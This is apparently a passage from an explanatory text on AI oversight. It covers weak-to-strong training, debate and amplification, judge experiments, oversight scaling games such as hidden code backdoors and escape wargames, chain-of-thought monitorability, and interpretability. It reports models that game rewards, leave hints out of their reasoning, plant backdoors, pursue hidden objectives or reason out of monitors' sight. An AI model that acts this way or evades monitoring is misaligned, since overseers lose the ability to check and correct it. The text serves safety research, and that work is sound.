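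The student almost always outperformed its teacher. On the language questions, the best method rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when the teacher disagreed. In chess, the researchers used a chain of models, each teaching a slightly stronger one. The chess result supports Christiano's hope that many small steps will be easier than one large one, but in preliminary experiments the chain helped only slightly with the language questions and didn't help with predicting preferences.

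The results were weakest for predicting which answers people prefer, which is what a reward model does in RLHF. The best method for this task was to give the student the ChatGPT answers before training, without labels showing which ones people preferred. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly for superhuman models without further research.

### Why the student does better

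A student that copied all its teacher's labels, including the wrong ones, would recover none of the gap. Burns and colleagues found some copying. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose at first, then fell as it learned the teacher's mistakes, sometimes before it had seen all the training examples once. On the language questions, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap, but finding the peak required the correct answers.

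Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, possibly because a large model can already do the task well and does not easily reproduce a small model's particular errors. If so, the student outperforms its teacher partly because it imitates the teacher imperfectly.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports part of this account with mathematics and small experiments. It concludes that the teacher has to be fairly good, and that its confidence has to match how often it is right. It also finds that too much training on the teacher's labels makes the student copy the teacher's errors. For one class of problems, and under certain assumptions, it proves that the student beats its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. Disagreement would then be a sign of progress, but people can't rely on this unless they know that the assumptions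 hold.

### Why people may be worse teachers

Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic about people supervising superhuman systems. Their large models had learned to predict human writing, not the output of the small models that trained them, so they had no particular skill at imitating the small models' mistakes and would be much better at imitating people's. A future model trained on a great deal of human writing could learn from ratings to say exactly what a person would say, even when the person is wrong. People may also make different kinds of mistakes from small models, such as all believing the same false theory, and these may be easier to copy.

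The experiments also used tasks that people could already do. The large models' training text probably included similar questions with answers, and a few imperfect labels might be enough to bring out that knowledge. Knowledge that nobody has written down might be harder to bring out. Burns and colleagues found some evidence against this worry using image-recognition models. A strong model that had been trained without any picture labels before the experiment still did much better than the weak model whose labels it was then trained on. But people could easily label those pictures correctly, so the experiment didn't test knowledge that nobody has.

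They suggest having eight- or nine-year-olds teach a strong model, to see whether human mistakes lead to similar results. They also want to know what happens when developers use a reward model trained this way to train another model. A reward model that is right about most ordinary answers could still misjudge certain kinds of answers, and the other model might learn to exploit those errors, much as the programs in the 2024 study passed the tests that students were likely to write.

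A student could recover most of the gap and still make too many mistakes. In the example above, a student that recovered 80 per cent of the gap would get 84 per cent of questions right and 16 per cent wrong. That would be impressive given such a poor teacher, but too unreliable to be the only check on whether a plan was safe.

People would also have trouble calculating that share for a superhuman system. Burns and colleagues could calculate it because they had the correct answers. On questions that nobody can answer, people could see that the student disagreed with them, but they could not tell whether it had recovered 10 per cent of the gap or 80 per cent, or had learned something they never meant to teach.

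## Using AI systems to help people judge other AI systems

Developers can try to give AI systems better supervision, rather than hope that the systems will outdo a poor supervisor. People who can't tell whether a long answer is right may still be able to judge smaller questions that would settle it, and AI systems can help find those questions and answer most of them. Most methods of scalable oversight, which aim to let people supervise systems that outperform them, rely on splitting a judgement that is too hard for anyone to make into parts that someone can judge.

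Two proposals from 2018 use AI systems to help people judge other AI systems. In one, called amplification, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, an AI system answers those, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the system on the combined answer so that it can handle questions of that size by itself, and the person can use it to answer bigger ones. If each question splits into ten, then after three rounds a single answer replaces 1,000 judgements on questions of the original size.

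Recursive reward modelling applies the same idea to ratings. People train AI assistants on tasks they can judge, then use the assistants to help them rate harder work. To help people rate a computer chip design, one assistant might estimate how hot the chip will get while another looks for security holes. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes both methods as ways to break a hard evaluation into simpler ones that people can supervise and recombine.

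Even crude help can be useful. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who could chat with an unreliable language model did substantially better on difficult tasks than the model did alone or they did without it.

Amplification depends on a person asking the right smaller questions. If an answer contains one bad step among thousands, the person has to think to ask about that step. In a debate, a second AI system looks for the bad step and earns a reward for exposing it.

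### Following a dispute to a single fact

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. The systems are equally strong, such as two copies of one model. Each answers the same question, and they take turns making short statements. The judge then decides which system gave the most true, useful information, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. If it is, the best strategy is to tell the truth, and a model trained on many debates should answer honestly even without a debate. Neither side has to defend a falsehood, because both may give the same answer or argue that the question is too hard to answer.

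*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One model writes the change, and a second claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The first model defends the value by tracing the function step by step. The second picks out one step, where the function calls a library (shared code written by somebody else), and claims that the library doesn't behave as the first model assumes. The first model quotes the library's documentation. The second replies that the company's servers run a different version from the one in the documentation. The person judging can now settle the dispute by looking up the version number.

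The judge has checked one fact and read almost none of the change. The result is still evidence about the whole change, because the second model had every reason to raise its strongest objection. A debater who abandons a line of argument loses, so the second model couldn't prolong the debate by switching to new objections.

### Why a limited judge can settle so much

With perfect debaters, a judge could settle questions far harder than any the judge could work out alone. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims there are 78,499 primes up to a million, one more than there really are. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but doesn't have time to test a million, so Alice must also say how many primes are in each half of the range. The true counts are 41,538 and 36,960, so if her figures add up to 78,499, at least one of them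 is wrong. Her opponent, Bob, points to a wrong one, and she has to split that half in the same way.

After 20 splits, one number is left, and Alice has to claim, say, that 912,673 is prime. Bob points out that it is 97 × 9,409. The judge has done 20 additions and one multiplication. A range of 2<sup>100</sup> numbers (more than 10<sup>30</sup>) would need only about 100 splits.

The same method works for a long computation. Alice states what the computer's memory would contain halfway through, Bob says which half contains a mistake, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step, which the judge can carry out to see who is right. The memory has to be small enough to write down, but the computation can be very long, because doubling its length adds only one round.

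PSPACE is the set of questions that a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, however long the computer takes. It includes every question in NP, where the judge checks a single certificate, and probably many more. Irving and colleagues show that ideal debate lets a judge who can only do quick calculations settle any question in PSPACE.

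Irving and colleagues call this an analogy because no real debater could always know which half of such a computation contains the mistake, and no person judges as reliably as a program. They also describe a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. The debaters narrow the dispute to whether "free functors are unique" follows from three statements they both accept, about forgetful functors and left adjoints. A judge who knows none of these terms might still see that it follows. The judge would then verify a step without understanding the proof, and Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this. The judge might miss a flaw because they don't understand the terms, and some human reasoning uses concepts that nobody knows how to reduce to mechanical steps.

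Their own experiment used a simple image classifier as the judge. Two debaters could see a handwritten digit, and the judge could see only a few of its pixels. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4 per cent of digits correctly. When an honest debater and a liar chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9 per cent of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 per cent. In these debates, the liar had to name a false digit at the start. When the liar could change the lie along the way, the honest debater's success rate fell to 74.4 per cent with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four.

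### Flaws that neither side can find

In the dispute about primes, Bob always knew which half was wrong. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020 what happens when he doesn't. Suppose Alice claims that a 2,048-bit RSA number is prime. A quick test like Gary Miller's shows that it isn't, so Bob knows she is wrong. She divides the possible smaller factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of these claims is false, but Bob would have to factor the number to find out which, and that is still infeasible. If he picks a claim at random, he has a one in 1,000 chance of picking the false one. Alice probably doesn't know which claim is false either.

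This is called an obfuscated argument. In the RSA case, Bob could explain the quick test to the judge. Barnes and Christiano found harder cases when people debated physics problems in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters could build long arguments for a wrong answer in which nobody could locate the mistake. Honest arguments were often long too, and one error could also ruin them. So in both cases, the judge heard one side insist that there was probably a mistake somewhere and the other insist that there probably wasn't. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 20 at random will miss it 98 per cent of the time.

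Amplification has the same weakness, because a person may split a question into parts that the AI system can't answer, without realising it.

The original theory avoided the difficulty by assuming that debaters had unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that an honest side can win with a manageable amount of computing, even against a dishonest side that uses vastly more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For the program change, they would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument in this form can be far too long to produce, even when the AI system's own version is short.

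### Making the debaters estimate

In the 2025 proposal, called prover-estimator debate, the prover, Alice, splits her claim into smaller ones. The estimator, Bob, now only has to say how likely each one is to be true, instead of finding the false one. Alice then chooses one of the smaller claims and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. She gains the size of his error if she is right and loses that amount if she is wrong. The debate continues with that smaller claim, and human judgement decides the last round.

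Suppose Alice's main claim is false because one of its ten parts is false, and neither side knows which. Bob can say that the main claim is false and that each part has a 90 per cent chance of being true. If Alice picks a part at random and calls his estimate too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten. On average she gains nothing, so hiding the flaw, even from herself, doesn't help her.

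An honest Alice, whose ten parts are all true, would gain 0.1 every time. But if her argument had 100 parts and Bob gave each a 99 per cent chance, she would gain only 0.01. The method therefore works poorly for true arguments that small doubts can overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a number ρ to measure how sensitive an argument is to such doubts. If the doubt about each part is at most ε, the doubt about the conclusion is at most ρ × ε. For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the claim is that most of them did. Here ρ is 4, so a 1 per cent doubt about each study creates at most a 4 per cent doubt about the claim. In a chain of 100 steps that all have to be right, ρ is 100, so a 1 per cent doubt about each step could leave the conclusion completely uncertain.

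This kind of debate is therefore poorly suited to long mathematical proofs, although a proof checker can verify them. It works much better for conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence.

The guarantee for honest provers assumes that they can find at least one argument with a low ρ and that they know whether each of its parts is true. Without such an argument, a true claim can lose. A false claim loses on average even if ρ is high, so the method errs towards rejection. Bob's work also grows exponentially with the number of parts in each round, so Alice can use only a few at a time.

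Even when these conditions hold, the honest prover may be guaranteed only a very small payoff. On a scale from −1 to 1, its guaranteed average payoff is 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>, where *d* is the number of levels of splitting. If ρ is 4 and there are nine levels, that is about one millionth, and training would have to respond to a difference that small. Three of the researchers later corrected the theorem because an earlier version of the paper had defined ρ wrongly.

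### Knowledge that comes from experience

These theories treat a superhuman system as a more powerful computer than its judge. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) think that the system's advantage is more likely to come from what it has learned. They argue that no physical machine, however intelligent, is likely to solve the worst cases of the hardest problems in NP. AlphaFold appears to solve one of these hard problems, probably because it has learned what natural proteins are like. This argument is a reason to study learning, but their theorems don't prove it.

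If they are right, debate may miss much of what matters. Suppose the system that monitors the dam has compared thousands of recordings and found a pattern of vibrations that usually comes before a collapse. The system may have no chain of reasoning for an opponent to attack, and the judge can't settle the matter by checking one recording. Barnes and Christiano also expected debate to work better for step-by-step reasoning than for knowledge gained from patterns in data.

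Lechner and colleagues add that debaters must learn what the judge counts as a good argument from the judge's verdicts alone. In one problem they constructed, debaters who oppose each other can give wrong answers in half of all rounds, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake. However, this result assumes that the cooperating debaters both try to find the correct answer. Irving and colleagues chose competition because developers can't assume this of AI systems, and two systems that share a reward could agree on a lie.

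The same paper shows that a judge's errors can multiply the mistakes debaters make while learning. For some problems, debaters would make at most *d* mistakes with a perfect judge. If the judge gets *k* rounds wrong, their mistakes can grow in proportion to *d* × *k*, so each wrong verdict can add about as many mistakes as learning the task again. A learner who is shown the answer after every attempt does much better. If *k* of those answers are wrong, they add only about *k* mistakes in the long run. The result concerns specially constructed problems, but it is a reason to doubt that a judge who is usually right is good enough for training.

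### What a judge learns besides the verdict

Even a debate that reaches the right verdict may influence the judge in other ways. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a hypothetical debater who correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe. Many pieces of evidence would prove this, and the debater chooses those that also hint that neglected maintenance caused the damage. Every statement is accurate and the verdict is right, but the judge may also form an opinion about who is to blame, which nobody debated.

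In one mathematical model of debate, a debater reports a probability in each round, and an opponent challenges any report that looks too far from the truth. The debater can shift every report slightly in one direction without provoking a challenge. Each shift reveals very little information, but it adds up over many rounds, and the debater still wins about as often as before.

Holland and colleagues suggest letting the opponent also challenge the average error over a run of recent rounds, because honest errors tend to cancel out and a deliberate lean doesn't. A run of 100 rounds can expose a lean about a tenth the size of the smallest one detectable in a single round. In the model, an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 60 per cent of the time, while a debater whose lean is large enough to detect wins less than 1 per cent of the time. Smaller leans still go undetected, and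 the judge has to do more work. The model measures how much information reaches the judge, so experiments are needed to find out whether people would notice such hints or change their minds because of them.

### Experiments with AI judges

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about a passage that the judge couldn't see, and debate helped the judge. That same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues also tested debate on tasks where the judge had all the relevant information, but found weak effects or none there. When the passage was hidden, debaters could help just by quoting it. Tasks where the judge has all the information are closer to the problem of superhuman work, where the overseer can see everything and still not know whether it is right.

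Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps in that second case. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. In some trials, the same model then played a critic who agreed or disagreed. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In scoring the judges, the researchers gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

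| Task | Strong model | Judge | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (could be chance) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (could be chance) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |

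In the three pairs where the critic helped, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Critics helped mainly by getting judges to accept fewer wrong solutions. Accepting a wrong solution is the error that does the most harm in training. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

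They also found that almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and that further rounds made no measurable difference. In the theory, nearly all of debate's power comes from having many rounds, so the experiment is better evidence for asking a second model for criticism than for the theory of debate. The tasks may not have needed longer arguments, since one input that makes a program fail is enough to show the program is wrong.

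Using debate in training is a harder test, because the models then have many chances to discover what fools the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared debate with ordinary training on an AI judge's ratings. With debate, the judge stayed accurate throughout training, and the accuracy of the model being trained peaked higher and didn't decline afterwards. But the paper also cites a 2026 experiment on mathematical problems in which the model's accuracy rose while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

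### Experiments with human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on ten scientific and technical subjects that few of them knew, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the subject. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

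| Set-up | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One person reads a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person hears a single AI system argue for one side | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Several people read a debate and cast weighted votes | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate are large enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance. But guessing would be right half the time, and one person with a debate did only slightly better. The judges also could not look anything up, unlike the person who checked the library's version number. When people read a debate on one question and then answered a related one, their accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but that increase could easily be due to chance.

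AI judges had less consistent results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, although that drop could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly improve the group's accuracy. In panels of similar judges, the only judge with the right answer switched to the wrong one more often than the only judge with the wrong answer switched to the right one. The opposite happened in more diverse panels. A laboratory that replaces human judges with AI ones to save time may therefore lose the benefit seen in the experiments with human judges.

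### How success falls as the gap widens

In these experiments the debaters were only moderately stronger than the judges. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied what happens as the capability gap grows. They had language models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to escape oversight and the other tries to prevent it. They measured each model's general ability by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, where a gap of 400 points means the stronger model should win about ten out of eleven comparisons. They then estimated how skill at each game rises with general ability.

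| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success with a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault that a model has planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7 per cent success rate is hardly better than guessing, though it makes debate look by far the safest of the games. A judge who picked a side at random would succeed half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. When the capability gap is wider, overseers generally do even worse.

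The games differed in who benefited from greater ability. In debates, stronger models were better judges but no better at misleading the judge, which is encouraging. In the backdoor game, greater ability helped attackers more than overseers. Stronger attackers were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but they were no better at hiding it.

The table already assumes the best possible chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. This resembles Christiano's hope of replacing one large step with many small ones. Every step has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiply each step's chance of success. The results below use their formula with invented ratings and an 800-point gap between the first overseer and the final system. In the middle column, the game gives overseers an advantage equal to 400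 extra points.

| Steps in the chain | Success if the game favours overseers | Success if it favours neither side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 31.9% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 32.6% | 0.2% |

A chain helps a lot when overseers have the advantage over a system as strong as they are. Otherwise, each extra step mainly adds another chance to fail. Even the best chain in the table fails two times out of three, so developers would gain more from finding tasks that favour the overseer than from adding steps.

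The estimates come from simplified games. The models were deceptive because the researchers told them to be, people would have found many of the backdoors obvious, and a model that escapes by persuasion in a simulation might not manage a real escape. Multiplying the chances assumes the steps are independent, but overseers in a chain may share blind spots or learn from earlier steps. A four-step chain would also require developers to build and check three intermediate systems before using the one they want, and a competitor who skipped those checks could build that system sooner.

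## Reading an AI system's reasoning and internal workings

The judge of a debate has to rely on what the debaters bring up. Overseers would know more if they could see how a system arrived at its answer. Since 2024 developers have made this much easier by training models to write out their reasoning before they answer. They did this mainly to improve the answers, but the text, called a chain of thought, is mostly in ordinary language. Someone who can't interpret a model's billions of settings can often learn from this text that the model is about to fake a test, and why. METR's investigators read this kind of text when they pieced together the attack on Hugging Face.

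*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper whose authors include Buck Shlegeris and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls the ability to monitor models' written reasoning a unique opportunity for safety but warns that it may be fragile. How long it lasts depends largely on why models need to write out their reasoning.

### What the text is for

A language model writes one token at a time. To choose each token, it runs its calculations through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only the results of the layers below it. A model with 100 layers can therefore do at most 100 layers of work in sequence before it has to write a token. It can then read that token back in at the bottom layer and continue from there, using the text as scratch paper.

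Writing out intermediate steps makes a large difference to a model's accuracy. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems, and an early OpenAI model's accuracy rose from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent.

The table uses an invented model with 100 layers. The last row describes a design, discussed below, in which the model feeds its internal numbers back into itself without turning them into words.

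| How the model works | Longest possible sequence of steps | Longest stretch with nothing to read |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 100 | 100 |
| Writes 10,000 tokens first | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Feeds its internal numbers back 10,000 times | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

If a problem takes thousands of steps that depend on one another, the model in the second row has to write out its intermediate results. This is the best reason to treat the text as evidence of the model's reasoning. The reason is much weaker for easy problems, because the model may have reached an answer before writing anything.

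### Text that leaves out the reasons

Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that the text can be misleading on easier questions. They gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A), then asked new questions. The models chose (A) more often, and on some tasks their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. Their written explanations gave other reasons for choosing (A) and almost never mentioned the pattern.

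Models trained to reason at length are better at stating what influenced their answers, but not by enough to rely on. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models questions that included hints to the answer. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. These experiments show that a model's written reasoning can leave out something that influenced the answer. They are weaker evidence about long plans, because following a hint takes so little reasoning that the model had no need to write it down.

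The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) points out that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

*Monitoring Monitorability* proposes three ways to test how much a model's written reasoning helps with monitoring it. Researchers can change one thing in the model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the text reveals the effect. They can set a task with several routes to the answer and check whether the text shows which one the model took. Or they can check whether the text reveals a property of the result, such as a flaw in a piece of code. Reading the reasoning worked better than watching actions alone, and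 the leading models of the time were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. A developer could therefore make oversight easier by choosing a smaller model that reasons for longer, though this would take more computing.

### How training changes the text

Developers mostly reward a reasoning model for getting the right answer. That reward doesn't require its written reasoning to stay readable, so the model could start using abbreviations that help it work out an answer but mean little to human readers.

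Training on the text itself is riskier. If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, it may keep cheating without mentioning it. This is Karnofsky's Lance Armstrong problem again, and it would spoil the evidence that overseers most want to see. But there can be good reasons to train on the text. For example, process supervision, which rewards a model for sound steps as well as for a correct answer, might make it safer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, accepts in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that process supervision may turn out to be the right choice even if it makes the reasoning less useful to monitors.

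The same brief warns that commercial pressure could close this window. Longer reasoning costs customers more money and makes them wait longer, so they will usually prefer a model that gets the right answer after 100 words to one that needs 10,000.

### Solving problems without writing

AISI tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing any working. It measured difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model tested solved problems that would take about 6 minutes.

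Both times are estimates that describe the problem, not how long the model spent on it. They also don't measure the number of steps needed, since a trick like the one for factoring 8051 can replace a long search. Astra may have solved some of the 40-minute problems by immediately recognising the right idea, rather than by doing the equivalent of 40 minutes of student reasoning in its layers. An overseer can't tell which happened, because the model gives its answer without reasons in both cases.

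Competition problems are also unusually compact. An engineer might spend 40 minutes opening files, running programs and reading error messages, and a model doing the same job would leave a record of those actions regardless of what it wrote about them. The result is therefore weak evidence about how much ordinary work a model could do without explaining itself. But a nearly sevenfold rise over every earlier model tested is large, and it means there are fewer problems for which a model has to write anything down. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude more broadly that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

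Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that researchers outside OpenAI had already noticed that Astra seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text. This put Pachocki in an awkward position, because he had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to measure and report how much of a model's reasoning is visible. The request has some official force in Europe, because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to report this to the EU's AI Office.

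### OpenAI's study of the causes

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, looked for the causes of these changes. It used two stand-ins for monitorability: how well a model reasons without writing, and how well it can control its written reasoning when instructed to.

Reasoning without writing improved as the underlying model got better at predicting text. The measure of prediction is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Some changes to the way a model's layers connect also helped. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the reasoning.

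Wang and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they get more intelligent. If they are right, some loss of monitorability comes with progress itself, even at a careful company. A developer can decide not to penalise what a model writes in its chain of thought, but lower perplexity is much harder to give up because it is the main thing developers try to achieve when they first train a model on text.

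The evidence on control is less consistent. In an earlier study, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning text and called this good news. Larger models were somewhat better at it, but control fell quickly with more post-training (the training that follows next-word prediction) and with longer reasoning. Reinforcement learning is a large part of post-training, so the two studies seem to conflict. The effect may well depend on what the reinforcement learning rewards.

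Both measures are imperfect, as Wang and colleagues say. A model that could solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, and one that can control its written reasoning on request may never do so otherwise. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a direct comparison of two models. It reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that this makes it more important to develop ways of auditing models beyond reading their chains of thought.

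### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Every language model does some of its reasoning in vectors, the long lists of numbers that pass between its layers. In an ordinary model, this reasoning has to stop at the top layer, where the model picks a token and throws away nearly everything in the vector. A choice among 100,000 possible tokens carries about 17 bits of information, while a vector of 10,000 16-bit numbers can hold up to 160,000 bits.

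A model could keep that information by feeding the vector directly back into the bottom layer. Shibo Hao and colleagues tried this with GPT-2 in 2024, first training it on written steps and then gradually replacing the steps with vectors. On a logic test that required searching through linked statements, the vector version got 97.0 per cent right, compared with 77.5 per cent for a version that wrote its reasoning. On school arithmetic, the vector version did worse, with 34.1 per cent compared with 42.9. Hao and colleagues found signs that one vector could represent several possible next steps at once, which would explain the logic result, since a written sentence usually describes only one.

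Another design, recurrent depth, sends the vectors through the same layers several times before the model writes anything. With either design, the number of layers no longer limits how long a model can reason without words. An overseer would lose the main reason to believe that a model's reasoning about hard problems will leave a readable trace.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether leading models work this way, because developers publish little about their architectures. The drop in Astra's monitorability doesn't settle the question. Some changes to architecture make models better at reasoning without writing, but Wang and colleagues found that better prediction does too.

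Redwood Research has proposed that companies work with outside evaluators to report the "opaque serial depth" of their models, which is the longest sequence of steps a model can take without passing through readable text. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public one from six months earlier, including those used only for internal research. Companies wouldn't have to show anyone their designs. The evaluators could interview employees, who would also have a way to report false answers. The request is modest, and the reports would show, before products depended on the change, whether the whole industry was moving away from readable reasoning.

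### Extracting features from a network

If a model doesn't write its reasoning down, people can still try to read its vectors. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says that for decades most experts thought this was hopeless, and he credits Chris Olah as one of the first to attempt it systematically. Success in Olah's field, mechanistic interpretability, would also help with the problem of the vault and its diamond, since researchers could look for information about tampering inside the predictor without relying on a reporter.

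A single neuron (one number in the network) may respond to academic citations, Korean text and requests to web servers, so looking at neurons one at a time to see what makes each active often fails. Networks seem to store many more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own pattern across many neurons. Researchers call such a pattern a feature.

For example, a network can represent three concepts with two numbers by giving them the directions A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), evenly spaced around a circle. Each concept's score comes from multiplying the vector by that concept's direction and adding up the results, as with AlphaZero's chess concepts. Negative scores are ignored. If the network is representing A, the vector is (1, 0), which scores 1 for A and −0.5 for the others, so only A shows up. If it is representing A and B together, the vector is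 (0.5, 0.87), and both score about 0.5. But if all three are present, they cancel to (0, 0), the same vector as when none is present. The method therefore works only when few concepts are active at once, which is usually true of text because most sentences have nothing to do with most subjects.

In a real network nobody knows the directions in advance. Researchers find them with a second, simpler network called a sparse autoencoder. It takes a vector *x* from the model and tries to rebuild it as a sum of features *d*<sub>*i*</sub>, each with a strength *f*<sub>*i*</sub> of zero or more. Training adjusts the features to make this quantity as small as possible:

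‖*x* − Σ *f*<sub>*i*</sub>*d*<sub>*i*</sub>‖<sup>2</sup> + λ Σ *f*<sub>*i*</sub>

The first part measures how badly the sum reproduces the vector. The second part penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. After training, researchers look at the passages that activate a feature most strongly, guess what it stands for, and test the guess by turning the feature up or down and watching what the model does.

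### What researchers have managed to read

In 2024 Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was active when a picture showed the Golden Gate Bridge or when text in any of several languages referred to it. When the researchers set this feature to ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. The collection of features was far from complete. Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them.

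A year later, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how features affect one another. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model took two steps without writing either one down.

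They also examined how the model added 36 and 59. One group of features computed the approximate size of the answer, while another computed its last digit, 5. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in school, which involves carrying the one. It had learned to explain addition from what people write but had learned a different method for doing it, so its explanation would have misled anyone who relied on it.

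The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even a short prompt could take a person hours to analyse. That is a serious limitation when models write 10,000 tokens before answering. Researchers at Google DeepMind had hoped that sparse autoencoders would help them recognise harmful requests in unfamiliar forms. In 2025 they reported that a much simpler method did better, and they made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

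Interpretability has been more convincing for investigating a particular suspicion. In one exercise, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The result doesn't show how much the internals mattered, since searching the training data also helped a lot. Amodei's stated goal is for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. OpenAI's call in September 2026 for better auditing methods suggests that the field was still some way from that goal.

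### Olah's curve

All these features have names because they match something people already think about. In the 2019 post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, alignment researcher Evan Hubinger described why features might match human concepts for a while and then stop doing so. The post is based on long conversations with Olah, although Hubinger stresses that it gives his own interpretation of Olah's views.

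The post describes a hypothetical graph of how understandable models are against how capable they are. A very simple model, such as a formula that predicts a house's price from its floor area, is easy to understand. A somewhat more capable model is harder to understand because its concepts are muddled and only partly work. As models approach human ability, their concepts become crisp, because people often draw good distinctions and a capable model will find them too. Beyond that point, models find better distinctions that people don't have, and become increasingly alien.

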